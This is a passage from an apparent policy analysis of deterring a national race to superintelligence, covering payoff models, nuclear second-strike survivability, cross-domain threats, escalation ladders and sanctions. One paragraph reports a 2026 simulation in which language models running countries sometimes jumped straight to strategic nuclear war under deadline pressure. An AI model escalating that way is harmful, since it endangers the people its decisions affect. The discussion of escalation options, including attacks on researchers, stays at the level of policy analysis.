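| Accelerated | Baseline | 74 | 54 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 26 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

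When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each by keeping to the baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. When c is 30, each country does best by matching its rival, which makes this a coordination game. Mutual restraint is stable if each country expects the other to hold back, and a mutual race is stable if each expects the other to accelerate.

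A country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, however large c is, because it will bear the shared danger either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A government considering a nuclear first strike risks retaliation if the strike fails, and can avoid that risk by waiting. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of disarming the enemy and costs nothing to launch, it is worthwhile only when the gain exceeds one-ninth of the harm from retaliation, so worse retaliation requires a larger gain. In the paper's model of the AGI race, waiting does not protect a country from its rival's mistakes, so a worse disaster does not make it more cautious.

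Punishment can restrain a country where shared danger cannot, because punishment falls only on the country that accelerates. With c = 10, an expected punishment of more than 14 would remove the incentive to accelerate alone, but it must exceed 24 if the rival is already accelerating. A deterring state that keeps racing thus needs a heavier threat than one that also holds back. S in the original inequality likewise depends on what the deterring state does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites as an advantage of mutual deterrence that it slows both sides, whereas a state trying to win a race slows only its adversary.

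Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round, and AGI has the same chance of arriving in every round. A country can then respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating in all later rounds. The threat of this response can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if, until it arrives, the countries do better when both hold back than when both accelerate. Each country must also be able to detect cheating. If the chance of arrival rose as the technology improved, restraint would probably become harder to maintain as AGI came close.

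Other models produce different results because the countries in them have different options and payoffs. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage among the options. Cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but in the one-shot game the two countries end up sabotaging each other. This is a problem for deterrence, because a state that expects sabotage whether or not it races gains little by holding back. Root finds that the prospect of "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes worsens the outcome, while growing shared risks could make cooperation possible.

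*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for a victory that does the winner more harm than good, and calculates how great the harm must be before a pause serves a state's own interest. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for both the United States and China. The disagreement is largely about how dangerous the race is and how much the winner would gain.

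### Where the calculation fails

Nobody knows how large V is. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would give a country only limited power over a nuclear-armed rival, which could still answer an invasion or a serious threat with nuclear weapons. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would offer complete dominance. If they are right, V is closer to 100 than to 1,000, and moderate threats might be enough to deter a race.

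But the racing government's beliefs are what count. Mueller argues that the expectations of leaders on both sides may matter more than the technology itself. This is a problem for the deterring state, which has a strong reason to make threats only if it thinks the prize is enormous. A rival that agrees will be hard to deter, and one that thinks the prize is small may not be racing in the first place.

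A single figure for V also averages very different outcomes. Suppose success is worth 1,000 if the state controls its superintelligence and −5,000 if it does not. With a 10 per cent chance of losing control, V is 400. At 20 per cent it is −200, and the state should not race even if nobody threatens it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a related weakness in its own model, which treats defeat by a rival state, nuclear war and a takeover by AI as equally bad. Most governments would presumably prefer defeat by a rival state to the other two. Allowing for this could make racing somewhat more tempting, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low.

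Governments may not go by expected value. With V = 1,000, a 5 per cent chance of success is worth 45 after costs, more than twice the value of holding back. Abecassis thinks cautious leaders might still refuse such odds, which would make denial more effective than the inequality implies. Delaney expects the American public to care much more about avoiding a world war than about dominating China, and notes that the United States could achieve most of its aims while both countries remain powerful. But leaders who fear ruin may gamble, and Delaney adds that giving in to threats could look weak even when it was sensible.

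The inequality also assumes that one decision-maker receives the gains and bears the losses. The US can race without its government deciding to, because American companies will continue unless the government stops them. Abecassis suggests that it may leave them alone for fear of hurting its chance of winning. Sabotage hits a company's own data centres, but most of the harm from sanctions or military retaliation would fall on other people. If a punishment did 35 units of harm to the country and a company bore a tenth of it, the company would count only 3.5 in its own calculation. The company's S may also be close to zero even when the country's is high, since a company that holds back alone can lose its customers to a domestic competitor.

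## Why punishment weakens once a rival has succeeded

Threatening punishment may not deter a state from racing to superintelligence, because punishment comes only after the act. If the state has succeeded by then, it may be strong enough to prevent the punishment or absorb it. Its leaders can foresee this while they are still deciding whether to race, so they will discount the threat from the start, even if the deterring state could hurt them badly today and sincerely intends to carry out the threat.

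Sabotage avoids the problem because it takes effect before the project succeeds. Nuclear retaliation has mostly avoided it too. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* lists several conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, including that the ability to retaliate very likely survives the first strike. Strategists call this a secure second strike. The fear is that a superintelligence could take away that ability to retaliate.

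### What a late punishment must threaten

In the running example, success is worth 100, the project costs 5 and has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, and holding back is worth 20. When the punishment fell on the racing state whether or not its project succeeded, the expected harm had to exceed 35. If the deterring state punishes only success, racing is worth

p(V − qF) − K

where q is now the chance that punishment reaches a state that has already succeeded. To bring this below 20, qF must exceed about 58. The figure is higher than 35 because the project succeeds, and so attracts punishment, only six times in ten. The harm that the deterring state must threaten, F, then depends heavily on q:

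| Chance of punishment after success (q) | Harm needed if V = 100 | Harm needed if V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65 | 1,065 |
| 0.5 | 117 | 1,917 |
| 0.1 | 583 | 9,583 |

A decisive advantage would both raise V and lower q, because whatever makes the prize so large also protects the winner. The necessary harm is almost 150 times as large at the bottom right of the table as at the top left.

No plausible sanction could do that much damage, but a nuclear attack might. A government that would lose its main cities could find even a one in ten chance of retaliation unacceptable. A nuclear threat therefore remains effective unless q is close to zero, while a modest fall in q is enough to make a mild threat fail.

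### Defences, disarming strikes and counter-threats

A winner with good enough defences would suffer little if the deterring state retaliated. Missile defence is the usual example, but stronger computer security could also protect the winner against cyberattacks, and an economy that no longer needed imports could protect it against sanctions.

A disarming strike removes the means of retaliation before anyone can use them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed such strikes in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours about their Foreign Affairs article on AI and nuclear deterrence. An attacker could destroy the weapons, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", or disable the networks that carry orders to them. Disabling the networks might not prevent retaliation, because some countries have prepared for the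 loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leadership was gone.

Counter-threats leave the deterring state's weapons intact but make its leaders unwilling to use them, because the winner could retaliate with something worse. The winner can deter them in this way without perfect defences or a perfect strike. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing American policy of "damage limitation", based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a state able to limit its losses can make more believable threats. Most academic deterrence theorists reject this view because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. If the policy's supporters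 are right, even a partial advantage could weaken the threat of punishment.

### Punishing the start, a threshold or the finish

A deterring state could try to avoid this problem by punishing a rival earlier, either for starting a dash or for crossing a threshold on the way, such as beginning intelligence recursion.

Early punishment has its own difficulty, which is that a dash may at first look like any other large AI project. Suppose rivals have only a 30 per cent chance of recognising and punishing a dash at the start, but a 70 per cent chance once recursion begins, and that success cuts the chance to 10 per cent. Suppose also that four projects in five get as far as recursion. With V at 100, the harm needed is:

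| What the deterring state punishes | Chance that the project gets that far | q | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 1.0 | 0.3 | 117 |
| Beginning recursion | 0.8 | 0.7 | 63 |
| Succeeding | 0.6 | 0.1 | 583 |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern should hold more widely. Punishment is most useful after rivals can tell what the project is and before the project can protect its owner. A state can shorten this period by advancing in small steps, so that rivals recognize the project later. Delaney suggests that the United States might slowly increase its chip stock and the size of its training runs, so that no single step would prompt China to act. Fast recursive self-improvement also shortens the period, because the project can protect its owner sooner.

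Some punishments also take time to do harm. One that inflicts 4 units of harm a month on the racing state takes about nine months to pass the original 35. If the recursion produced a superintelligence in six months, the state would suffer 24 units and could then perhaps force its rivals to stop the punishment. A missile attack takes less than an hour, so it would remain usable much later than an economic punishment.

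The threat of punishment may still deter a rival after it finishes training a superintelligence, because it must then turn the model into weapons or defences that work against nuclear forces. There is a serious argument that it could never do so.

### Fearon's case that nuclear vulnerability will last

James Fearon makes this argument in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on the size of its armed forces, which depended on its population and economy. North Korea has 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion, and American superiority has not persuaded it to give them up. An AI boom that made one country enormously richer would not by itself change the position of its nuclear-armed rivals.

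Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the result depends at least as much on what each side has at stake as on its strength. A state facing conquest by the winner of an AI race could accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

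To escape this, the winner would need either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, missile trucks, bombers and hidden weapons stores almost simultaneously, which would take thousands of uncertain steps. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, all of them would work only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent reliability, the chance would be about 90 per cent. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real target, so an attacker could hardly know which reliability figure was closer to the truth, and Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could estimate it.

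The target can make the attacker's job harder still:

- It can build decoys, which are much cheaper than real launchers.
- It can choose its movements by tossing a coin in private, which no AI can predict without information it does not have.
- It can isolate its command systems from outside networks and send orders using codes printed on paper.
- It can hide weapons in places that are hard to search. One suggestion is to keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where no enemy submarine hunter can follow.

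Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and even if the winner stopped all of them, its rivals could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. A desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into enemy cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

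Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control the minds of enemy leaders, but thinks we can no longer discuss policy sensibly if we assume a future AI could have any power that physics permits. Fearon also accepts that AI could make a first strike more effective without making it reliable. States would then build more weapons and change how they operate them, which could be expensive and dangerous.

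If this is right, q stays well above zero for a state defending its survival. The surviving weapons would discourage the winner from using its superintelligence to conquer a nuclear rival, but they might do little to discourage it from finishing the project. A government has much less reason to risk nuclear war over a trained model than over an invasion, and its rival may not believe a threat to do so. States without nuclear weapons would get no protection unless a nuclear ally was willing to risk war for them.

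### Limits on what a computer can find

In the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of RAND gives a more technical reason to expect nuclear forces to survive. Geist argues that more sensors and more powerful computers will not be enough to find all of an enemy's weapons. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of the book, explains the two parts of the argument.

Sensors fail and enemies plant false information, so an analyst needs some theory of which reports to ignore. Collecting more reports doesn't solve this problem, because they may be false too. AI could also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the fear of a disarming strike with Geist's view of AI as a "fog of war machine" that improves deception.

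The second part comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it grows. Many arrangements of launchers could produce the same sensor readings. If there are 100 sightings and each is either a launcher or a decoy, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. New readings rule some out, but they also have to be reconciled with all the others. In the worst case, this work grows faster than anyone can add computing power, and the correct answer comes too late for a commander to use.

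Lin points out two gaps in this second part. The worst case may never occur on a real battlefield, and a computer can often find a nearly optimal answer with far less work. But a nearly optimal answer would help less in a disarming strike than in ordinary combat, because an attacker that finds 95 of 100 missile trucks may still lose several cities to the remaining five.

Arguments about what computers cannot do also tend to rely on unproven conjectures, so they do not set firm limits on a superintelligence. Geist's point about false data is stronger because it would hold however fast the computer was.

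### How an AI lead might break nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They emphasize how quickly such a state could develop and field new weapons more than the threat from any one weapon. Fearon's countermeasures all take time to prepare, so another state might still be building decoys against one weapon when the next arrived.

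In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains how this might happen without any exotic invention. He argues that cost is the main reason a disarming strike has been out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses the competition. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

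The leading state could then afford large fleets of radar satellites to look for the wakes of submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The interceptors matter most, because with them the first strike would not have to destroy every target. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* notes that the United States now has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. At that rate, six interceptors would have a better than 99 per cent chance of stopping one warhead, so the whole stock would be enough for about seven warheads. A single submarine can carry as many as 200, which would require 1,200 interceptors, and one or two warheads would probably still get through.

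Pimpale thinks the best time to strike would be a quiet day in peacetime, when Russian and Chinese missile trucks would be in their garrisons and most submarines would be in port. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response.

The cost estimates are the weak point. Pimpale examined the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration a little over 20 per cent. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by 50 to 70 per cent, but the interceptor example requires a fall of 99 per cent. Pimpale expects components to become cheaper too, because a satellite instrument that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But manufacturing costs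 would also have to fall almost to zero, and there is less evidence that AI can cut those costs.

Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead in AI into a workable disarming strike. The lagging state's nuclear weapons would still work during those years, so punishment would remain possible for longer than in the simple version of the argument, where it becomes impossible as soon as the project succeeds. But the lagging state would know that its weapons might soon stop working, which could tempt it to use them or to attack the AI projects and satellites behind the threat. Pimpale expects attacks on the leading state's AI to work only if they come before that state has trained the models it needs.

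### Whether rivals can adapt in time

Fearon and Pimpale disagree partly about who would adapt faster. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who see this as the critical question, mostly agree with Fearon that nuclear deterrence will survive, because the defender has many options and the attacker has to defeat all of them. Some of these options are simple, such as hanging netting over roads, driving missile trucks faster or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. A country can do all of this without AI as good as its rival's.

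But a nuclear power can be slow to adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union took years to respond, which left part of its nuclear force exposed, though the United States never came close to being able to destroy every Soviet weapon.

Winter-Levy worries more about advances that rivals cannot see. Rivals would notice a country filling the ocean with sensors or launching thousands of interceptors, and could start preparing. But if the country found a better way to analyse the satellite pictures and intercepted signals it already collects, they would see no sign of it. If AI went from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months, such an advance could make a rival's forces vulnerable before the rival knew anything had changed. However,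 better analysis only helps to find weapons. It can't stop the missiles that survive an attack, and the equipment that could stop them is large and conspicuous.

The need for secrecy also limits what the winner can do with its advantage. As Pimpale observes, a state can reveal that it can disarm its rival and hope that the rival gives in, but the rival can then work on countermeasures. If the state keeps the ability secret, it gains nothing unless it launches a nuclear war.

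Armed forces may take a long time to use what AI makes possible. Perry World House (2026), introducing a new project on AI and nuclear risk, argues that the pace of AI matters less than how fast militaries can absorb it, and it expects them to take years. A president would also have to trust an AI's assurance that it had located every enemy weapon. Winter-Levy notes that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not accept an attack. Superintelligence could greatly shorten the technical delays, but it would do less to overcome a leader's reluctance.

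Secure second-strike capabilities therefore look likely to survive an AI race if progress takes several years and rivals pay attention. The main exception is very fast recursive self-improvement, where the evidence is too thin for much confidence either way.

### What leaders believe

Technical arguments cannot establish whether a threat of punishment will deter, because leaders act on what they expect, as Mueller stresses, and they may overestimate or underestimate AI. If the racing state's leaders expect superintelligence to make them invulnerable, a threat to punish success will not deter them, even if Fearon is right that the weapons would get through.

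The deterring state's beliefs matter just as much. If it trusts its nuclear forces to survive, it can wait to see what the rival does with its superintelligence, but if it expects to lose them, it has a reason to act while it still can. The most dangerous combination may be a deterring state that thinks nuclear deterrence is about to fail and a racing state that thinks it is safe, because the deterring state would see strong reason to attack and the racing state would not expect it.

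In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. Fearon likewise considers a planned attack unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which two governments each fear that the other will strike first. AI could make such fears hard to dispel, because a state cannot easily prove that it has not found its rival's submarines.

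Mueller advises a country that leads the AI race not to exaggerate the military power it expects to gain, especially if its rival is already nervous. The US government could follow this advice and still fail to calm China, because AI companies are much more prominent on the subject and attract investment by promising that their technology will change everything.

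## Threatening military retaliation for an AI project

A nuclear-armed state can do terrible harm to a racing state at almost any point before the AI project succeeds, and perhaps afterwards. But starting an AI project kills nobody and takes no territory, so the racing state may not believe that anyone would go to war over a data centre.

### Answering one kind of act with another

Cross-domain deterrence means threatening to respond to one kind of action with a different kind. In *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, the political scientists Lindsay and Gartzke (2016) give the example of threatening economic sanctions or a military strike in response to a cyberattack. The practice is ancient. Sparta and Athens tried to deter each other, Sparta with its army and Athens with its navy. The term came into use in the Pentagon around 2010, when American officials worried about attacks on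 satellites and computer networks, and about Chinese moves at sea that were too small to justify a military response.

States link domains because an opponent blocked in one will look for a way forward in another. In 1940 the Royal Navy stood in the way of a German invasion of Britain, so Germany tried to defeat the Royal Air Force first, and later turned to submarines. Similarly, a state that cannot safely attack a nuclear-armed rival might hope to overtake it by racing to superintelligence, and a rival that expects to lose that race might fall back on the weapons it already has. Erica Lonergan, writing for Perry World House, suggests that a state could put pressure on an AI developer's government by threatening its energy supply, data centres and access to chips.

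Linking domains makes threats harder to understand. A Pentagon working group concluded in 2010 that new kinds of weapon had no visible history of use and no common norms about proportionate replies. Lindsay and Gartzke report that the group feared one side's attempt to calm a crisis could provoke the other to strike first. Manzo (2011), in *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations*, proposed judging attacks on satellites and networks by their real-world effects. For instance, bombing might be a proportionate reply to a cyberattack that killed as many people as a bomb would. This rule provides only a weak justification for using force against an AI project, because all the feared effects are still in the future.

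The choice of weapon also affects whether a threat is believed. Lindsay and Gartzke (2020), in *Politics by many other means*, argue that states want their threats to be credible, effective and cheap, but can rarely have all three at once. Ground troops make a threat to fight credible because they are hard to withdraw. Ships and aircraft can hit harder at long range, but they can also leave. Cyberweapons depend on secrecy, so a state that reveals one to make a threat lets its rival fix the flaw it exploits. NATO could station troops in its rival's path in West Germany, but a state that wants to deter an AI project has nowhere comparable to put them, so it has to rely on the less credible weapons.

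### Whether anyone would believe it

A threat of force has the same red-line problem as a threat of sabotage. As Lonergan points out, a government cannot clearly forbid something it cannot describe. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead and by how much. The deterring state could think its rival had crossed the line while the rival thought it had not.

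A vague threat can still deter. Delaney notes that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew it could enter NATO airspace without consequences. However, both sides know where NATO's border is and that crossing it is an offence, while there is no such agreement about training a large model.

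Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues deals with threats to punish attacks on AI projects, but much of it applies to threats against the projects themselves. Leaders usually dislike the public commitments that would make a threat more believable, because they want to keep their options open. A precise red line also tells the rival how far it can safely go. Mueller adds that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly drawn such lines over the past decade and then done nothing. China has also issued many "final warnings" over the years, and Delaney thinks Washington might mistake a serious one for another bluff.

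### Leaving something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling proposed a way to make a disproportionate threat believable. A state that would never deliberately start a nuclear war over a limited issue can still take steps that might lead to one, such as putting its forces on alert or sending warships into disputed waters. Accidents, misread signals or pressure on local commanders could then cause a war that neither government chose. Schelling called this a threat "that leaves something to chance". The state only has to be willing to run a risk, which is much easier to believe than a willingness to commit suicide. Van Hooft, writing about American alliances in Osinga and Sweijs's collection, notes that this uncertainty might be enough to deter attacks on allies, but doubts that allies could safely count on it.

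The running example shows how the idea might apply to AI. Suppose that success is worth 1,000 to the racing state, so that racing is worth 575 more than holding back, and that a war would cost each side 10,000. Suppose too that the rival's success would cost the deterring state 1,000. Since the project has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, stopping it would save the deterring state 600 on average. It would plainly not choose a war costing 10,000 to save 600, but it might accept a small risk of one:

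| What the rival's success would cost the deterring state | Largest risk of war it would accept | Smallest risk that would deter the racing state |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 per cent | 5.75 per cent |
| 1,000 | 6 per cent | 5.75 per cent |
| 2,000 | 12 per cent | 5.75 per cent |

In the first row, no risk that the deterring state would accept is large enough to deter its rival. In the second, the threat works only within a very narrow range of risk, and no government could control the risk of war that precisely. In the third, the range is much wider. The threat is therefore most believable when the deterring state fears losing the race much more than its rival wants to win it, as might happen if the deterring state expected to be conquered if it lost and its rival expected only greater wealth and influence from winning.

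Some of the risk would arise even if nobody created it deliberately. Delaney notes that China seems unable to strike the American mainland with long-range missiles that Washington could recognise as non-nuclear. An American president who saw missiles flying towards a data centre in Texas would have to decide within minutes whether they carried nuclear warheads. This makes a Chinese strike more frightening, but it also gives China a strong reason not to launch one.

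The danger restrains both sides only if both recognise it. *Against racing to AGI* argues that mutual deterrence can slow AI development without a fight only if those in charge believe that going ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or war. Secret operations can undermine this shared belief. Lindsay and Gartzke explain that a state that has broken into its rival's nuclear command system cannot say so without losing its access, so the rival may keep taking risks because it wrongly believes its weapons will work.

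### What nuclear threats have achieved

The best-known statistical studies of nuclear coercion appear to disagree. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened military force to make another change its behaviour. States with nuclear weapons were no more likely to get what they wanted than states without them. In the raw figures, they succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this by arguing that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing whatever is in dispute, and that using them would have severe consequences for the state that made the threat.

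Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) looked only at crises between nuclear-armed states. It counted each side of each crisis separately, which gave 52 observations. The state with the larger arsenal achieved its aims a little over half the time, and the state with the smaller one about one time in six. Kroenig argues that a state with more weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore accept a higher risk of one.

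The findings can both be true because Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons helps, while Kroenig asked whether having more of them than a nuclear-armed opponent helps. Kroenig's sample is small, and some of the observations are not independent because they come from the same crisis. Both studies give China reason to doubt that nuclear threats would stop an American dash. Sechser and Fuhrmann's results suggest that such threats seldom make a government change course, and Kroenig's suggest that the United States, with several times as many warheads as China, would have the advantage in a crisis. Russia, whose arsenal is about the size of America's, would be better placed on Kroenig's account.

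Like Pape's list of bombing campaigns, these studies mostly leave out threats that prevented a dispute from starting, so a threat made before a dash begins might succeed more often than the figures suggest. But a racing state that already had the chips, data centres and researchers would probably see a demand to hold back as a demand to give something up.

### What nuclear doctrines cover

The published doctrines of the nuclear powers give some idea of which non-nuclear acts they might answer with nuclear weapons. The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might consider nuclear use after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure or on nuclear command and warning systems. The Biden administration's 2022 review was less specific. It limited nuclear use to extreme circumstances but kept the aim of deterring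 a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects.

Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also allows a nuclear response to actions against important state or military sites that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

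A rival's AI project does not easily meet any of these conditions because it is not an attack. A large strike on American data centres might well meet the American conditions. The doctrines are therefore more useful for protecting an AI project than for threatening one. China also could not openly make a nuclear threat against an American project without abandoning its no-first-use promise, which it has maintained for more than 60 years.

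Russia's nuclear doctrine offers a partial precedent for treating a technology as a threat before anyone uses it. Separately from the conditions for nuclear use, it lists military dangers that nuclear deterrence is meant to counter, including a rival's deployment of missile defences and hypersonic weapons. A government could add a rival's rush to build superintelligence to such a list without promising to go to war over it.

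In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would follow this principle, because automatic launch might appeal to a weaker state that was falling behind.

### From sabotage to war

A deterring state would probably not begin with a nuclear threat. In 1965 the strategist Herman Kahn popularised the escalation ladder, which describes a crisis as movement through a long series of increasingly dangerous steps. Hendrycks and colleagues propose such a ladder for AI, and Delaney adds more violent possibilities to it, including repeated assassinations of leading researchers and nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would wreck electronics across the continent.

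| Step | Effect on the AI project | Harm outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | None directly, though it reveals targets | Very little |
| Covert sabotage | Spoils training runs or makes chips fail | Very little |
| Open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants | Interrupts work | Power cuts and lost computer services |
| Assassination of researchers | Slows research | Deaths and widespread fear |
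| Missile strikes on data centres | Destroys chips and buildings | Deaths, lost services and a risk of war |
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude | Could set AI back by years | Severe damage to the whole economy |
| Threats to assets unrelated to AI | None directly | All of the harm |

The first two steps are almost pure denial, and the last is pure punishment. In between, the threat becomes more punitive as more of the harm falls outside the project. High-altitude nuclear explosions would count as denial if the only aim were to stop AI, but they would do the country so much other damage that losing the AI project would hardly matter. Hendrycks and colleagues set the thresholds on their ladder by whether an attack is covert, open or physical, which could mislead a government trying to judge how an attack would look to its victim. An open cyberattack that deletes a developer's code might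 do less harm to the public than a covert one that causes a long power cut.

Escalating slowly gives the two governments time to negotiate, and Delaney thinks it would show the racing state the deterring state's limits, even if nobody had announced them. China could show that it was serious with a series of cyberattacks, without going straight from threats to missile strikes.

A fast intelligence recursion might not leave enough time to escalate gradually. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put language models in charge of countries in simulated nuclear crises. The models generally escalated through the intermediate steps, but under a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini sometimes jumped directly from conventional fighting to strategic nuclear war. Language models are a poor guide to how presidents behave, but a government that believed a rival was weeks away from superintelligence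 would face real deadline pressure.

### Retaliation as a shield

The racing state can also threaten to punish anyone who attacks its AI project, and in some respects this threat is easier to make than the deterring state's. Once the project is under way, the deterring state has to start the violence, while the racing state only has to respond. The deterring state would also be trying to make its rival change course, and nuclear weapons seem to work poorly for that, whereas the racing state would be using them to protect its own territory.

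Mueller thinks the American and Chinese arsenals probably do a lot to discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure. Crippling the American AI industry with missiles would take more than a few strikes with low casualties, and a bigger campaign could well lead to nuclear war. But there must be some level of violence below which neither country would consider a nuclear response, though neither the attacker nor the victim is likely to know in advance where it is.

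Small attacks are also easier to hide. A state could not bomb an American data centre anonymously, but it might plausibly deny having corrupted a training run or paid a criminal to cut a cable. A government that expects to remain unidentified has little reason to fear retaliation. Attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less, so a nuclear-armed racing state should expect a lot of minor sabotage and few missile strikes. A racing state therefore benefits from being able to trace attacks, and Mueller notes that this ability has the added advantage of threatening nobody.

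The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter limited attacks by a state that is losing the race. If China damaged American data centres, the United States could damage Chinese ones, but China might be happy with this exchange if it were behind. Mueller compares it to giving up a rook in chess to capture the opponent's queen. Suppose that the leader has ten large data centres and the follower has four. If each loses half, the gap falls from six to three. If each loses all of them, the leader's only remaining advantage is its researchers and its methods. The follower would do badly only if the two sides lost equal numbers, because after four losses each it would have none and the leader would have six.

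To deter a state in this position, the leader must threaten something that state values more than its AI industry. That brings back the problem of proportion, because the attacker may doubt that the leader would bomb a naval base or risk a wider war over damaged chips. Both sides would then be making cross-domain threats that the other had reason to doubt.

A racing state could make its threat of retaliation more believable by placing data centres near cities, where an attack would kill civilians and create pressure to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, recommends building them far from cities, so that AI projects remain easy to attack without starting a war. A data centre's location could therefore be evidence of a government's intentions, though cheap land and electricity will usually explain it better.

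Automating the retaliation would remove any doubt about whether a leader would order it. Kahn imagined the extreme case, a doomsday machine that would retaliate without a human decision. Lonergan warns that speed and automation would make it harder to reassure a rival, because the rival could not be sure that anyone could call off the punishment. A false alarm could also start a war, and few governments would want to take that risk to protect a training run.

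Some forms of retaliation need no special commitment because the victim would want to carry them out anyway. After an attack, a government might expel the attacker's intelligence officers and exclude its companies from sensitive work. Threats of this kind are credible but probably too mild to deter a state that fears for its survival.

### Whether China would attack and America back down

Delaney estimated a 70 per cent chance that China would fear an American superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance of an effective Chinese attack and a 60 per cent chance of an American retreat. These estimates also imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to give way. That outcome would not necessarily mean war, because cyberattacks alone could cause a six-month delay and the United States might just rebuild.

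The overall estimate of about 25 per cent is sensitive to the two judgements about behaviour. It would rise to 45 per cent if both were 80 per cent, and fall to 11 per cent if both were 40 per cent. Delaney treats the steps as largely independent, but also points out that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce American response.

Delaney doubts that China would attack, partly because physical strikes on another great power's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms and Chinese leaders might not change their thinking in time. But norms can shift quickly. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s, and a war over Taiwan could make attacks on American data centres seem much less extraordinary. Mueller raises the possibility that Beijing would rather not attack at all, and would instead let American companies do the expensive pioneering work,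 then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use.

Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. China would be more likely to get its way if it offered to slow down as well.

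## Trade and financial sanctions as punishment

Governments can impose trade and financial sanctions without risking nuclear war, and they do so regularly, so a state racing to develop AI has less reason to doubt a threat of sanctions than a threat of missile strikes. It may still doubt that sanctions would hurt enough, or soon enough, to matter.

### Hurting an economy and starving a project

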